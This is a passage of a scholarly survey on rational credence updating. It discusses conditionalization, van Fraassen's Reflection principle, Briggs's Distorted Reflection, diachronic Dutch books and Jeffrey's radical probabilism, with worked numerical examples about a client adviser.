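In *Updating for Externalists*, Gallow (2018) concludes, "If you are a conditionalizer, then you shouldn't be." He describes a game in which Bonnie hides a ball under one of three cups. You guess cup 2, and she will then show you that one of the other cups is empty. Suppose you will learn either "not cup 1" or "not cup 3", but not that this is all your evidence. As with the green sphere, conditionalizing raises your credence in cup 2 from 1/3 to 1/2 either way. Since you know this in advance, Gallow says, you might as well adopt 1/2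 now. But if you did, conditionalizing would then raise your credence again, to 2/3.

Bernhard Salow noticed that an agent could use such experiments to deceive itself. Suppose you want to believe that you are popular, and you have credence 1/3 that you are. You ask a friend who knows the truth to put the ball under cup 2 if you are popular and under another cup if you are not. Your friend then shows you an empty cup other than cup 2. If you conditionalize, your credence rises to 1/2 whatever the truth is. Repeating the procedure raises it to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9.

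Salow concludes that such experiments are impossible, because evidence always reveals what one's total evidence is. Gallow thinks they may be possible and that, if they are, the agent should give up conditionalization. He proposes another update rule, which he says has the highest expected accuracy of those such an agent can actually follow. The rule agrees with conditionalization whenever the evidence does reveal what the agent's total evidence is, and an agent that follows it can never expect an experiment to raise its credence in a favoured proposition.

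Schoenfield, by contrast, shows that if an agent's new credences may depend on which total evidence it receives, the agent maximizes expected accuracy by conditionalizing on the fact that E is its total evidence, as she recommends for the green sphere. But Carr points out that this rule gives a strange result for a clock with no markings. Jane glances at the clock and can tell the time only to within a minute either way. If it is 4:21, she learns that it is 4:20, 4:21 or 4:22. Each minute would give her different evidence, so if she knew exactly what her evidence was, she would know the exact minute. Schoenfield's rule therefore makes her certain that it is 4:21, although she cannot distinguish 4:21 from 4:20 by looking.

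Carr blames the way Greaves and Wallace set up the choice between plans. They assess the accuracy of a set of credences even in situations where the agent doesn't hold them, yet they tie the agent's evidence to what it would learn in each situation. Carr proposes separating the evidence that guides the update from facts about what the agent learns in each situation. The agent then has credences about those facts too, and Jane can divide her credence equally among the three times.

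This does not always restore conditionalization. Suppose there are four equally probable possibilities, and you will learn either that one of the first three is true or that one of the last three is. If you learn the former, conditionalization gives each of the first three a credence of 1/3. One natural way of filling in Carr's framework gives 1/2 to the first and 1/4 to each of the next two, because you might have learned the other thing if either of those two were true. Gallow's update gives the same answer. Carr offers her framework only to show that such a theory is possible, and she leaves several details open.

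If an agent conditionalizes and then discovers that its evidence works like this, it may therefore have an accuracy-based reason to change its rule. The rule it should adopt depends on which plans are available to it, and Schoenfield, Gallow and Carr disagree about which plans those are.

### Doubting one's own rationality

An agent can also know exactly what its evidence is but still doubt whether it has responded well to that evidence. In another of Carr's examples, a reliable friend tells Jane that someone has almost certainly drugged her tea. The drug makes people's credences too high or too low for their evidence, and they can't feel its effects. In fact Jane hasn't taken the drug and her credences are perfectly rational, but it seems she should be unsure whether they are.

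Carr argues that accuracy-based theories cannot easily allow such doubt. They assume that a rational agent knows how to measure accuracy and how to choose between plans. An agent that knows both could work out which priors and update rule are rational, so it would have no doubt about either. Carr's framework allows doubt about what one's evidence is, but she suspects that accuracy-based theories may be unable to allow doubt about priors and update rules. She adds that this might show that the theories are untenable.

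A related problem arises for "conciliatory" views, on which people should become less confident when equally able thinkers disagree with them. Many able philosophers reject these views, so anyone who follows one should apparently lose confidence in it. Adam Elga replied in 2010 that a conciliatory rule should make an exception for itself. *Are There Indefeasible Epistemic Rules?* (Bradley 2019) quotes Elga's general claim that a fundamental rule, meaning one whose application no other rule governs, "must be dogmatic with respect to its own correctness". Elga defends the claim with a version of Lewis's magazines. An editor who recommends certain toasters presents those recommendations as good, and can't consistently add that a rival's contrary recommendations are better. Elga concludes that an editor who rates their own magazine first is only being consistent.

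Bradley replies that a magazine's advice is not fundamental. If the editor knows that a rival has a larger budget and tests more products, she should tell readers to prefer the rival. Elga's argument protects a conciliatory rule only if that rule is fundamental, and Bradley finds no argument that it is. Without one, he thinks, exempting the rule from its own advice is ad hoc. He holds that every simple rule of this kind has an open-ended list of exceptions, including one for evidence against the rule itself, and that the only rule without exceptions is an "Uber-rule", perhaps infinitely long, that gives the right response to every possible body of evidence.

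Even the Uber-rule is open to doubt, according to Bradley. Suppose something looks red to you, and the right response is to be 90 percent confident that it is red. An informant then tells you, falsely, that the right response to such an experience is 50 percent confidence. You become less sure what the Uber-rule requires, and your confidence that the object is red might fall to 70 percent. But you need not have broken the Uber-rule, because 70 percent may be what it requires of someone who has both seen the object and heard the informant.

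Bradley suggests that a Bayesian prior could encode the Uber-rule. An agent with such a prior might drop one simple rule after another as evidence against each came in, while conditionalizing throughout. If so, Elga's argument and Bradley's reply concern different kinds of change. Bradley shows that an agent can have good reason to abandon a rule such as "believe what experts say", but not that it can have good reason to replace the function that determines its response to all its evidence.

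Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, argues that an agent with an immodest method in Lewis's sense expects its credences to be accurate but need not think they are rational. He imagines Modini, a student who is modest about her philosophical opinions. She was 95 percent confident of one answer to Newcomb's problem, a much-disputed puzzle about choice, but dropped to 75 percent when she learned how experts divide. Some senior students then persuade her that rational people ignore such evidence and trust their own judgement. She now thinks her 75 percent is probably irrational, but she keeps it because she expects that ignoring evidence of her own fallibility would make her less accurate.

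Immodesty gives Modini a reason to follow her rule even while she doubts it, but Christensen argues that modest views can't be defended this way in general, because modest people should also listen to others about how to measure accuracy. Suppose the senior students persuade another modest believer, Armod, that plain distance from the truth is the right measure. By that measure, his credence of 0.75 has an expected error of 0.375, while a credence of 0.95 would have one of only 0.275. He can no longer defend his modest credence as the more accurate one, yet it seems no less reasonable than before.

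Christensen concludes that modest views don't need rescuing. Evidence that a belief is irrational usually calls for revising the belief because it also suggests a condition, such as tiredness or lack of oxygen, that leads people to believe falsehoods. What the senior students told Modini and Armod about rationality didn't suggest any such condition, so the two can reasonably keep their credences while thinking them irrational.

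His argument also challenges the idea that expected accuracy explains why a credence is rational. If someone has watched many throws of a die and a sixth of them landed on two, she should have credence 1/6 that the next one will, whether or not she has ever thought about the accuracy of credences. If she does think about it and uses squared error, she will expect 1/6 to be the most accurate credence because it is already hers. The adviser's expected error of 0.1875 likewise follows from her conditional credence of 0.25, so it gives her no independent reason for that credence. Christensen allows that philosophers can still use squared error to test an agent's method from outside, much as they check its credences for coherence. They would then need a reason to prefer squared error to plain distance, other than that it gives the verdict they wanted.

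## The case for permitting change: trusting one's later self

The betting and accuracy arguments both judge a rule by the credences an agent has now. An agent might also give weight to what it will think later. If the first adviser found out that next month she would have credence 0.4 that her client prefers candour, she might take that as a reason to have credence 0.4 today, much as she would if she learned that an expert on the client had that credence. Bas van Fraassen turned this idea into a principle called Reflection in *Belief and the Will* (1984). The statistician Michael Goldstein had published essentially the same argument a year earlier.

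### Reflection and the martingale property

Write P for the agent's present credences and P₁ for its credences at some later time. Reflection requires that

P(H given P₁(H) = r) = r,

for every r that the agent thinks it might come to have as its credence in H.

A second property follows from this one. Suppose the agent is sure that it will have some precise credence in H. By the probability axioms, its present credence in H is an average of its credences on each supposition about that later credence, weighted by how probable each is:

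P(H) = Σ P(H given P₁(H) = r) × P(P₁(H) = r).

Under Reflection, r can replace each conditional credence on the right, so

P(H) = Σ r × P(P₁(H) = r).

The present credence therefore equals the expected later credence, a condition called the martingale property. An agent that meets it may be sure that it will change its mind, but its expected change in credence is zero. The first adviser expects to be at 0.25 with probability 0.4 and at 2/3 with probability 0.6, which averages to 0.5, her credence today.

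She also satisfies Reflection, as does any agent that is certain it will conditionalize on true evidence. Briggs (2009) proves this in *Distorted Reflection* for agents who know their own credences and whose possible evidence is mutually exclusive and covers every case. Such an agent will end with credence r in H if and only if it learns one of the propositions E for which P(H given E) is r. Supposing that it ends at r, its credence in H is an average of those conditional credences. Each of them is r, so the average is also r.

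The agent must be certain that it will conditionalize. Van Fraassen argued that any agent that conditionalizes satisfies Reflection, but Jonathan Weisberg pointed out that the argument confuses the opinions an agent might in fact reach with those it thinks it might reach, since an agent that will always conditionalize may still worry that it won't.

### From bets to commitments

In 1984 van Fraassen defended Reflection with a Dutch book modelled on the one Lewis devised for conditionalization. We can illustrate it with Christensen's counterexample, an imaginary drug called LSQ that makes people 99 percent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Suppose your credence that you can fly is 0.001, you think there is an even chance that you will take LSQ, and you know that nothing else would raise your credence to 0.99. Your credence that you can fly, conditional on your later credence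 being 0.99, is still 0.001, so you violate Reflection.

A bookie pays you 10 cents for a bet that pays him $100 if you can fly. The bet lapses unless your later credence that you can fly is 0.99. He also sells you, for $49.45, a side bet that returns $98.90 if your later credence is 0.99. If you take the drug, your credence rises to 0.99, and he sells you a plain bet on flying for $99. You lose $98.90 on the two flying bets. The side bet's return covers that loss, but you are still down the $49.45 you paid for it. If you don't take the drug, the side bet returns nothing and you lose the same $49.45.

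In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995), van Fraassen no longer wanted to rely on such arguments. They assume a model of decision-making that may be too simple, and he saw no reason to make the study of opinion depend on it. His new argument starts from a weather forecaster who at 6 p.m. announces a 50 percent chance of rain and updates the figure overnight. Suppose the forecaster's manual implies that the figure at 8 a.m. will be below 20 percent whatever data arrive. People who can't wait until morning use the evening forecast as the best available estimate of the morning one, but his procedures guarantee that it is a bad estimate. He should therefore revise his procedures, and this conclusion doesn't depend on anyone betting against him.

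Van Fraassen concludes that an agent's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions it thinks it may have at a given later time, a principle he calls General Reflection. The principle also applies to vague opinions, such as that rain is between two and three times as likely as not. He gives a parallel argument for people who simply believe things, without assigning probabilities. Suppose someone's policy will lead her, whatever she observes, to rule out a possibility that she now leaves open. If that possibility is actual, her present belief is true and her policy is certain to replace it with a false one.

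Both versions of Reflection rest on a view about what it is to state a credence, which van Fraassen calls voluntarism. As Green and Hitchcock (1994) describe it in *Reflections on Reflection*, people who report their credences are undertaking commitments and not merely describing themselves. Van Fraassen imagines asking someone to marry him and hearing that she fully intends to, and that 78 percent of such intentions lead to marriage. Both statements may be true, but she has treated her intention as evidence about herself. He thinks people make a similar error when they coolly predict that they will hold a mistaken opinion while expecting to be in full control of their opinions.

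Voluntarism allows changes that no rule dictates. In van Fraassen's account, an agent's policy may resemble the rules of chess, which permit several moves and let the player choose. He denies that conditionalizing is the only rational way to change one's mind, and offers Reflection as part of an answer to "if not Conditionalization, then what?"

### What the principles allow

Suppose a third adviser, more cautious than the other two, starts with the same table of credences. Like the second adviser, he plans to move to a credence of 0.4 after a complaint. But he also discounts the absence of a complaint, and would then move only to 17/30, or about 0.57.

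| Adviser | Credence in V after a complaint | Credence in V after no complaint | Expected later credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (conditionalizes) | 0.25 | 2/3 | 0.50 |
| Second (discounts complaints) | 0.40 | 2/3 | 0.56 |
| Cautious (discounts both) | 0.40 | 17/30 | 0.50 |

For V alone, General Reflection allows all three plans, because 0.5 lies between the two later credences in each row. It rules out only a plan that would move the adviser's credence in the same direction whatever happened. The martingale property excludes the second adviser's plan, because he can foresee that his credence will rise by 0.06 on average. It allows the cautious adviser's plan. His credence will be too high after a complaint and too low otherwise, but he expects the two errors to cancel out on average.

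He still violates Reflection, because he plans to adopt opinions that he does not now trust. Under his plan, his later credence in V will be 0.4 if and only if a complaint comes, so his current credence in V given that later credence equals P(V given a complaint), or 0.25. Likewise, given that his later credence will be 17/30, his current credence in V is 2/3.

He also fails the weaker tests if they cover more than V. His present credence that the client prefers candour and complains is 0.10. That credence will be 0.4 after a complaint and 0 otherwise, so its expected later value is 0.16. More generally, suppose an agent will become certain of E just when E is true, and will then have credence q in H. Its expected later credence in "H and E" is q × P(E). The martingale property requires this to equal P(H and E), so q must be P(H given E), which is conditionalization.

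Van Fraassen also derives the original principle from General Reflection in a different way, by applying the range test to the expected values of quantities. Let a quantity be 0.6 if the cautious adviser ends at 0.4 and V is true, −0.4 if he ends at 0.4 and V is false, and 0 if he ends anywhere else. Once he knows where he has ended, his expected value for this quantity will be 0, because 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0. The range of his possible later expectations therefore contains only 0. But his expected value today is 0.10 × 0.6 − 0.30 × 0.4 = −0.06, which is outside that range. So an agent with precise credences, who always knows what they are, must satisfy the original principle to satisfy General Reflection in full.

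For an agent that learns by becoming certain of things on a known list, then, trusting one's later self allows no more freedom than the arguments against changing the rule do. It allows more when the agent does not know in advance how it will respond. Suppose the first adviser is about to spend a weekend with her predecessor and expects to return with a new view of complaints. Conditional on a complaint coming next week, she thinks she is equally likely to move to a credence of 0.4 or 0.1, which average to her present conditional credence of 0.25. If she would now defer to whichever credence she ends up with, she satisfies Reflection, although she has no account of what her predecessor might say or how it should bear on the client's tastes. An observer could afterwards describe her as having conditionalized on the fact that she came back with 0.4, but she did not need a rule for getting there.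 The main constraint in theories of learning without a fixed rule is the martingale property.

If an agent knows she will later assign 0.4 and trusts that figure, Reflection requires her to assign 0.4 today rather than keep 0.25. Reflection therefore permits her to change her rule only if she trusts the process that produces the change and has already taken account of whatever she can foresee about the result.

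### Drugs, Sirens and forgetting

People often should not trust their later opinions. If you are certain that you will take the drug LSQ and that it will make you 99 percent confident you can fly, Reflection requires you to be that confident now. Ulysses, who expects the Sirens to change his mind about steering towards the rocks, would be foolish to compromise between his present opinion and his later one.

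William Talbott's counterexample relies on ordinary forgetting rather than a drug or enchantment. You are eating spaghetti. A year from now you will have forgotten this dinner, but you will remember that you ate spaghetti about one night in ten, so your credence that you had it tonight will be 0.1. That future credence gives you no reason to doubt now that you are eating spaghetti. In a case from Frank Arntzenius, you lose no memories at all. Monks toss a fair coin to decide whether you will travel to Shangri-La by the mountains or by the sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories on arrival with memories of the mountains. You go by the mountains and can see them around you. Once you arrive, you will remember the trip accurately, but you would have had the same memories if you had gone by sea, so your credence that you came by the mountains will fall from 1 to 1/2.

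Richard Jeffrey proposed restricting Reflection to later opinions reached by "reasonable" transitions. Van Fraassen thinks the principle can stand as it is, and he answers every proposed counterexample with a dilemma about whether you will be in control of your opinions at the later time. If you will not be, because you will be dead, comatose, hypnotised or on mind-bending drugs, nothing you say then will express an opinion of yours, so Reflection has nothing to apply to. If you will be in control, integrity requires you to commit yourself now to changing your mind only for good reasons.

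Van Fraassen illustrates the second half with a team of scientists who discover that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism. None of them is a materialist, but all will lack the nutrient for the next five years. He thinks they should say that, having been warned, they will take care not to mistake a new inclination for a considered opinion. They should not predict their conversion as they would predict grey hair. He compares them to people who forecast rain from the pain in their chilblains and who require more pain before forecasting it once the chilblains get worse.

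On forgetting, van Fraassen suggests that a year from now you should have a definite opinion about how often you ate a certain food but only a vague one about whether you ate it on any particular day. A vague opinion that covers the whole range from 0 to 1 is compatible with any credence you have today.

This defence is convincing for hypnosis but less so elsewhere. Someone who has drunk a bottle of wine and feels sure he can drive home seems to have a real opinion, and a foreseeably bad one. Van Fraassen admits that such cases form a slope with no clear stopping point. The advice about forgetting also requires more vagueness than the evidence seems to warrant. On arrival at Shangri-La, you know that the monks tossed a fair coin and that you can't tell from your memories how it landed, so a credence of exactly 1/2 looks reasonable.

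Green and Hitchcock defend Reflection as a description of a mildly idealised thinker whom they call Rational Joe. Joe sometimes misjudges how strongly his evidence supports a claim, but he corrects such errors as soon as he notices them, and he expects to overestimate as much as he underestimates. His expected later credence is therefore right even though any particular later credence may be wrong. Briggs objects that most people are not like Joe and know it. Merely thinking that you might take LSQ or lose your memory is enough to violate Reflection, and it is hard to see how admitting this possibility could be a fault.

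### Briggs's qualified principle

Briggs uses the proof that conditionalizers satisfy Reflection to restrict the principle. Under Qualified Reflection, an agent must defer to its later credences only if it is certain that it will conditionalize and that the evidence it conditionalizes on will be true. LSQ violates the first condition if it distorts your response to evidence, and the second if it makes you certain of false evidence. Forgetting violates the first, because you will have credence 0.1 that you ate spaghetti when your present conditional credences call for something near 1. According to Briggs, the trip to Shangri-La also violates the first condition.

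Hardly anyone is certain of never making a mistake, so Briggs adds a formula for everyone else, called Distorted Reflection:

P(H given P₁(H) = r) = r − D.

D is the amount by which the agent expects r to exceed the credence it would have reached by conditionalizing on true evidence. For the cautious adviser, D is 0.15 when r is 0.4 and −0.1 when r is 17/30. In the simplest version of the drug case, where a later credence of 0.99 is no evidence about whether you can fly, D is 0.99 minus your present credence, so the formula leaves your credence unchanged. If you think God might announce that you can fly, D is a little smaller, because you might reach 0.99 for a good reason.

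Distorted Reflection is a theorem of the probability calculus, so every agent with coherent credences satisfies it, including the cautious adviser. It therefore gives no grounds for condemning a change of rule. It helps an agent work out how far to trust an opinion it expects to have.

### Incoherence and self-doubt

If an agent may reasonably violate Reflection, the Dutch book argument for it must be flawed, and the same flaw might undermine the Dutch book argument for conditionalization. Christensen drew roughly that conclusion and held that opinions at different times need not cohere. Briggs replies that an agent could not draw inferences over time or make plans unless her earlier and later selves cohered better than two strangers do, and tries instead to distinguish the two arguments.

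Someone who believes a contradiction is incoherent, but someone who believes that she believes a contradiction is only doubting herself, and she may be wrong. Briggs uses this contrast to build a test, which holds fixed the bets the agent actually accepts and checks how they would pay in other possible situations. The bets reveal incoherence only if they lose money in every situation. If you never take LSQ, you never buy the $99 bet, but you still hold the two bets you made at the start. In a possible situation where you took the drug and cannot fly, those two would earn you $49.55, so the book reveals self-doubt. In the book for conditionalization, the later bet depends on what the agent learns. If the agent cannot be mistaken about its evidence, as Lewis assumed, then that evidence is true in every situation under consideration, and the bets lose in all of them.

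Mahtani (2012), in *Diachronic Dutch Books*, objects that the test gives the wrong result for people who know their own credences. Suppose you think you might forget that you ate spaghetti tonight, and that a year from now someone will offer you a bet on whether you did, so that you will find out whether your credence is 0.1. Your credence will then be part of your evidence, so by Briggs's method the test must ignore situations in which you have a different credence, and you lose in all the remaining ones. The test classes you as incoherent, even though the only change is that you will know your credence.

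Briggs accepted this result in correspondence with Mahtani, reasoning that a true conditionalizer must know that she will conditionalize, not just happen to do so by luck. Mahtani finds this too demanding. She describes a chess spectator who hears from a reliable master that one player can force checkmate in two moves. The spectator quickly works out the right answer, but she isn't certain that she has made no mistake. It would be harsh to call her incoherent. Mahtani concludes that the Dutch books for conditionalization and Reflection either both succeed or both fail.

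Rescorla agrees that the test fails, and he distinguishes the two books on the ground that only the one for Reflection needs a bookie who knows your later credence. Suppose you take LSQ but the bookie wrongly thinks you haven't. He never offers the $99 bet, so if you can't fly you keep your $49.55. One might reply that you will at least know your own credence, and that the bookie should know as much as you do. Rescorla denies that people know their own credences. For example, a defence lawyer who is privately confident that his client is guilty may have persuaded himself that he thinks otherwise.

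If the agent and the bookie might both become certain of something false, no bookie can guarantee a loss for an agent who has coherent credences and conditionalizes. Rescorla shows that this holds even if she violates Reflection. The hardest case for Rescorla is when she becomes certain that her later credence in H is r, but her present credence in H on that supposition is a different number, s. If she conditionalizes, her credence in H becomes s, so she is wrong about her own credence. But she will then refuse the bookie's last bet, which is priced for someone whose credence is r, so the bookie cannot be sure of a profit.

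Rescorla allows that there may be a good betting argument for a much weaker principle, which applies only to agents who cannot be wrong about their own credences. He regards this as harmless because no such agents exist.

Van Fraassen (2023) replies in *Reflection and conditionalization* by defending the principles that Rescorla rejects. He points out that the debates about Reflection and about Dutch books overlap but are distinct, and proposes to judge ways of updating, as well as coherence at a single time, by the practical requirements they meet. He places Rescorla's results "in the borderland between theories of cognition and formal epistemology". The failure of the Dutch book barely weakens his 1995 argument, which did not use one. But that argument assumed that the agent knows its present credences and will know its later ones, so Rescorla's doubts about self-knowledge apply to it too.

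### Learning or damage

Briggs gives an example in which it is unclear whether a foreseen change would be an improvement. You are agnostic about God and are considering a doctorate at William James University, where all the professors hold that people can choose what to believe. You expect that the degree would leave you 90 percent confident that God exists. If you think it would damage your standards, you should not treat that prospect as evidence. If you think it would train you to notice a kind of evidence you have been missing, your credence now that God exists, on the supposition that you will reach 0.9, should be 0.9. If you think it would teach you something but also lead you to overrate it, your credence on that supposition should be between your current credence and 0.9.

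One way to decide is to compare how probable the change would be if H were true with how probable it would be if H were false. A move from 0.5 to 0.9 is justified only if the change is nine times as probable if God exists as it would be if God didn't. If the seminars would convert you just as surely in a godless world, your conversion would be no evidence that God exists, and the same is true of LSQ. The second adviser's move from 0.5 to 0.4 is justified only if ending at 0.4 is two-thirds as probable when the client prefers candour as when the client prefers comfort. By his own table it is only one-third as probable, since 20 percent of clients who prefer candour complain, compared with 60 percent of those who prefer comfort.

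An agent that can foresee how its opinion will change must either change it now or have some reason to distrust the process that will change it. Foresight alone does not settle which. In an example from Luc Bovens, a scientist at a small-town university believes that she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She also knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt such discoveries within three months, and that they are right to. Briggs holds that if she expects to receive true evidence and respond to it soundly, she should lower her confidence today.

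The agent makes all these judgements with its present credences. If it is wrong about how often contented clients complain, or too suspicious of its teachers, it may mistake learning for damage. A change in the update rule itself raises a further difficulty. Briggs assumes that agents can reasonably be certain that conditionalization is the right way to update, and excludes an education that would justifiably lead someone to question it. The first adviser can use Qualified Reflection to decide whether to trust what her predecessor teaches her about complaints, but she cannot use it to decide whether to stop conditionalizing altogether, because it applies only to someone who is certain that she will continue.

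## The case for permitting change: learning without a fixed rule

Conditionalization applies when an agent becomes certain of something, but people often learn without becoming certain of anything they could state. Richard Jeffrey thought such learning was typical. He proposed a more general update rule to cover some of it, and argued that rational learning need not follow that rule either. He called this view radical probabilism.

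### Evidence that leaves no certainty

Suppose the client leaves the first adviser a voicemail on a bad line. She can't make out the words, but it sounds like a complaint, and her credence in E (that the client has complained) rises from 0.4 to 0.7. She can't conditionalize on E, because she isn't certain of it. Jeffrey conditioning instead averages the two credences she would have had if she had known for certain:

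P′(H) = P(H given E) × P′(E) + P(H given not-E) × P′(not-E).

Here P is her old credence function and P′ her new one. Her new credence that the client prefers candour (V) is 0.25 × 0.7 + 2/3 × 0.3, or 0.375. If the message had been perfectly clear, P′(E) would have been 1 and the formula would have given 0.25, as conditionalization does. The formula extends to any partition, meaning a list of possibilities exactly one of which is true.

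A defender of conditionalization can reply that the adviser did become certain of how the message sounded. Suppose she already thought that a complaint was 3.5 times as likely to sound that way as a message that wasn't a complaint, and that the sound revealed nothing else about the client's tastes. Conditionalizing on the sound would then also have given her credences of 0.7 in E and 0.375 in V.

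In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey answers with an example from Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell. You know that you are about to hear a recording of Shakespeare read by either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and your credence in each is about 0.5. As soon as you hear the voice, your credence in Gielgud rises to about 0.9. Definite features of the sound justify the change, but you couldn't describe them, and you wouldn't recognise a correct description if someone else wrote one. You therefore had no earlier credence conditional on that description. Someone who understood your hearing perfectly might say afterwards that you had conditionalized on the description, but you couldn't have used it to work out what to believe.

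### Changing how one reads the evidence

Jeffrey conditioning, like conditionalization, is rigid. It leaves both P(H given E) and P(H given not-E) unchanged. In the Shakespeare example, suppose your credence that the reader loved Vivien Leigh, Olivier's wife, is 0.9 if he is Olivier and 0.1 if he is Gielgud. Hearing the voice gives you no reason to revise either figure. Your overall credence that the reader loved her falls from 0.5 to 0.18 only because you now think the reader is probably Gielgud.

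Given rigidity, Jeffrey's formula follows from the probability axioms. Conditionalization follows in the same way if the agent also becomes certain of E. Jeffrey concludes that conditionalization is right only when the agent fully believes the new evidence and the evidence's relevance to every other proposition has not changed. He also mentions proofs that, on some measures of distance between credence functions, Jeffrey conditioning makes the smallest change that satisfies rigidity and gives the partition its new credences. He denies that these proofs justify the formula, because they already assume that the conditional credences should stay fixed.

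Suppose the adviser notices that the client is laughing on the voicemail. She still has credence 0.7 that it is a complaint, but she now thinks a complaint made with a laugh is weaker evidence of a taste for comfort. Her credence in V given E rises from 0.25 to 0.4. If her credence in V given not-E is still 2/3, her new credence in V is 0.4 × 0.7 + 2/3 × 0.3, or 0.48, instead of 0.375. If the client later confirms that it was a complaint and she conditionalizes on that, her credence in V will be 0.4, the same as if she had used the second adviser's discounting rule.

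An agent who drops rigidity therefore changes how she will interpret later evidence. But unlike the second adviser, she now has a conditional credence of 0.4 that matches her response, and she has heard something that might justify it.

Jeffrey's formula can describe her change, but only trivially. Each of the four cells in her table settles both whether the client complained and what the client prefers. Within a single cell there are no proportions left to alter, so any revision of the table counts as Jeffrey conditioning on the four-cell partition, and the formula gives no reason for the new credences. Jeffrey says that using such a partition is "simply to start over from scratch".

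Richard Bradley (not the Bradley of the "Uber-rule") develops this side of Jeffrey's view in *Radical Probabilism and Bayesian Conditioning* (2005). He argues that a change in conditional credence can be basic, meaning that it cannot be analyzed as the result of conditioning on some fact. He also argues that rigidity can fail when a change in someone's beliefs gives them grounds to revise a conditional belief. He therefore regards methods of conditioning as tools in the "art of judgment" rather than valid rules of inference.

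### Why the order of updates can matter

Conditionalizing on two facts gives the same result in either order, but with Jeffrey conditioning the order can matter. Suppose the adviser hears the original voicemail, without the laughter, and a vague remark from a colleague who knows the client. She decides that the voicemail should put her credence in E at 0.7 and that the remark should put her credence in V at 0.6. Whichever update she makes second, she ends up with exactly the credence it sets, but it changes the credence she set first.

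| Procedure | Final credence in V | Final credence in E |
|---|---|---|
| Voicemail sets E to 0.7, then remark sets V to 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Remark sets V to 0.6, then voicemail sets E to 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Likelihood ratios, in either order | 0.47 | 0.66 |

According to Wagner's *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, Diaconis and Zabell proved that two such updates give the same result in either order exactly when neither changes the credences in the other's partition. In this case the order matters, because the voicemail lowers the adviser's credence in V and the remark lowers her credence in E.

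Wagner argues that the order can matter without the adviser being irrational, even though she hears the same two things. Following a point that Rudolf Carnap made to Jeffrey in the late 1950s, he says that a final credence of 0.7 reflects both the voicemail and everything she believed before it. If she hears the voicemail first, it moves her from 0.4 to 0.7, which multiplies her odds on a complaint by 3.5. If she hears the remark first, her credence in a complaint has already fallen to 0.36, so moving to 0.7 multiplies her odds by about 4.1. The voicemail counts for more in the second case, so she has not responded to the same evidence in the same way.

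The computer scientist Judea Pearl recommended a method called virtual evidence, in which the agent specifies how strongly the evidence favours one possibility over another. The adviser treats the voicemail as favouring E by 3.5 to 1 and the remark as favouring V by 1.5 to 1. She multiplies the cells of her table by these likelihood ratios and rescales them so that they add up to 1. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the result, so she ends with a credence of about 0.47 in V whichever evidence comes first. The method assumes that the voicemail and the remark are independent sources of evidence.

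The ratio must compare odds. Jeffrey once proposed dividing the new credence by the old, which gives 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, for the voicemail. But an adviser who started with a credence of 0.6 in a complaint would then end with 1.05, which isn't a possible credence. Wagner reports that Jeffrey found a remedy when he learned of the problem but never published it. Hartry Field had already given a version based on odds in 1978. Daniel Garber objected that an agent who kept repeating the same experience would approach certainty. If the adviser replayed the voicemail and multiplied her odds by 3.5 again, her credence in a complaint would rise to 0.89, although she had heard nothing new. The objection succeeds if the ratio depends only on the sound, but not if it measures what she learns from a hearing, because it should then be about 1 when she replays a message she remembers.

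Pearl's method thus gives the adviser a stable way to combine ratios, but it doesn't supply them. If she worked out the 3.5 from earlier credences about what such a message would sound like, she is conditionalizing on the sound. If she instead arrived at it by listening, she has made a new judgement that her old credences didn't determine.

### Coherence and uncertain evidence

A rule for uncertain evidence can expose an agent to a Dutch book. Suppose an adviser's rule is to raise her credence in V given E from 0.25 to 0.4 after a voicemail, whatever it leads her to think about E. Armendt's *Is There a Dutch Book Argument for Probability Kinematics?* shows how a bookie who knows such a rule can profit from it. ("Probability kinematics" is Jeffrey's name for his method.) The bookie buys a bet on V conditional on E at the old price and sells it back at the new price after the voicemail. With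 the $100 bets and the side bet from the book against the second adviser, this adviser also loses $6 whatever happens.

The bookie faces a harder case when the rule raises the conditional credence after some voicemails and lowers it after others, depending on the new credence in E. His first bet must then lapse unless her new credence in E falls within a certain range. He can buy this bet at the old price only if her credence in V, supposing that the client has complained, is the same whether or not she also supposes that her credence in E will fall in that range. Armendt finds this independence condition plausible for most propositions. For example, if a coin is fair, the next toss has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads however much you have come to doubt that it is fair. The condition fails for propositions about the agent's own beliefs and for anything correlated with them.

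The change might also depend on something other than the new credence in E. Armendt asks what this could plausibly be, and one candidate is the client's laughter. If the adviser already thinks that V has a probability of 0.4 given a complaint made with a laugh, she will charge $40 for a $100 bet on V conditional on such a complaint, and the bookie gains nothing. If she thinks that laughter makes no difference to V but plans to let it change her credence in V, the bookie can guarantee her a loss.

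In *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, Skyrms (2006) starts from a more general result about prices. Suppose an apple costs $1 today and an orange $3. Tomorrow an orange will cost $1 and an apple either $1 or $2. A trader can sell an orange today for delivery tomorrow, buy two apples with $2 of the proceeds and keep the remaining dollar. At worst, he will swap one apple tomorrow for the orange he owes and keep the other apple. Riskless profits are possible exactly when today's prices are not a weighted combination of the price lists that might hold tomorrow.

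Credences can be treated as the prices of tickets that pay $1 if a proposition is true. To avoid a sure loss, an agent's credences today must be an average of the sets of credences it might have tomorrow. This requirement doesn't involve evidence or an update rule.

Skyrms then asks when this requirement leads to Jeffrey conditioning. Suppose the adviser will hear the voicemail tomorrow and the day after will receive a written message that settles whether there was a complaint. She will conditionalize on the message, so her credence in V will become 0.25 if there was a complaint and 2/3 if there wasn't. Her credence in V tomorrow must be the average of these two values, weighted by how likely she then thinks each case is. If her credence in a complaint is 0.7 tomorrow, her credence in V must be 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.375. A credence of 0.48 would expose her to a sure loss.

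This argument assumes that she learns only about E from the voicemail and the written message. If the voicemail might also change her view of what complaints mean, she needn't end at 0.25 or 2/3, and the argument no longer requires her to use Jeffrey conditioning. Skyrms adds that the argument for ordinary conditionalization has the same limit. If an agent may learn more than the truth of E, coherence doesn't require it to conditionalize on E alone, even if it becomes certain of E.

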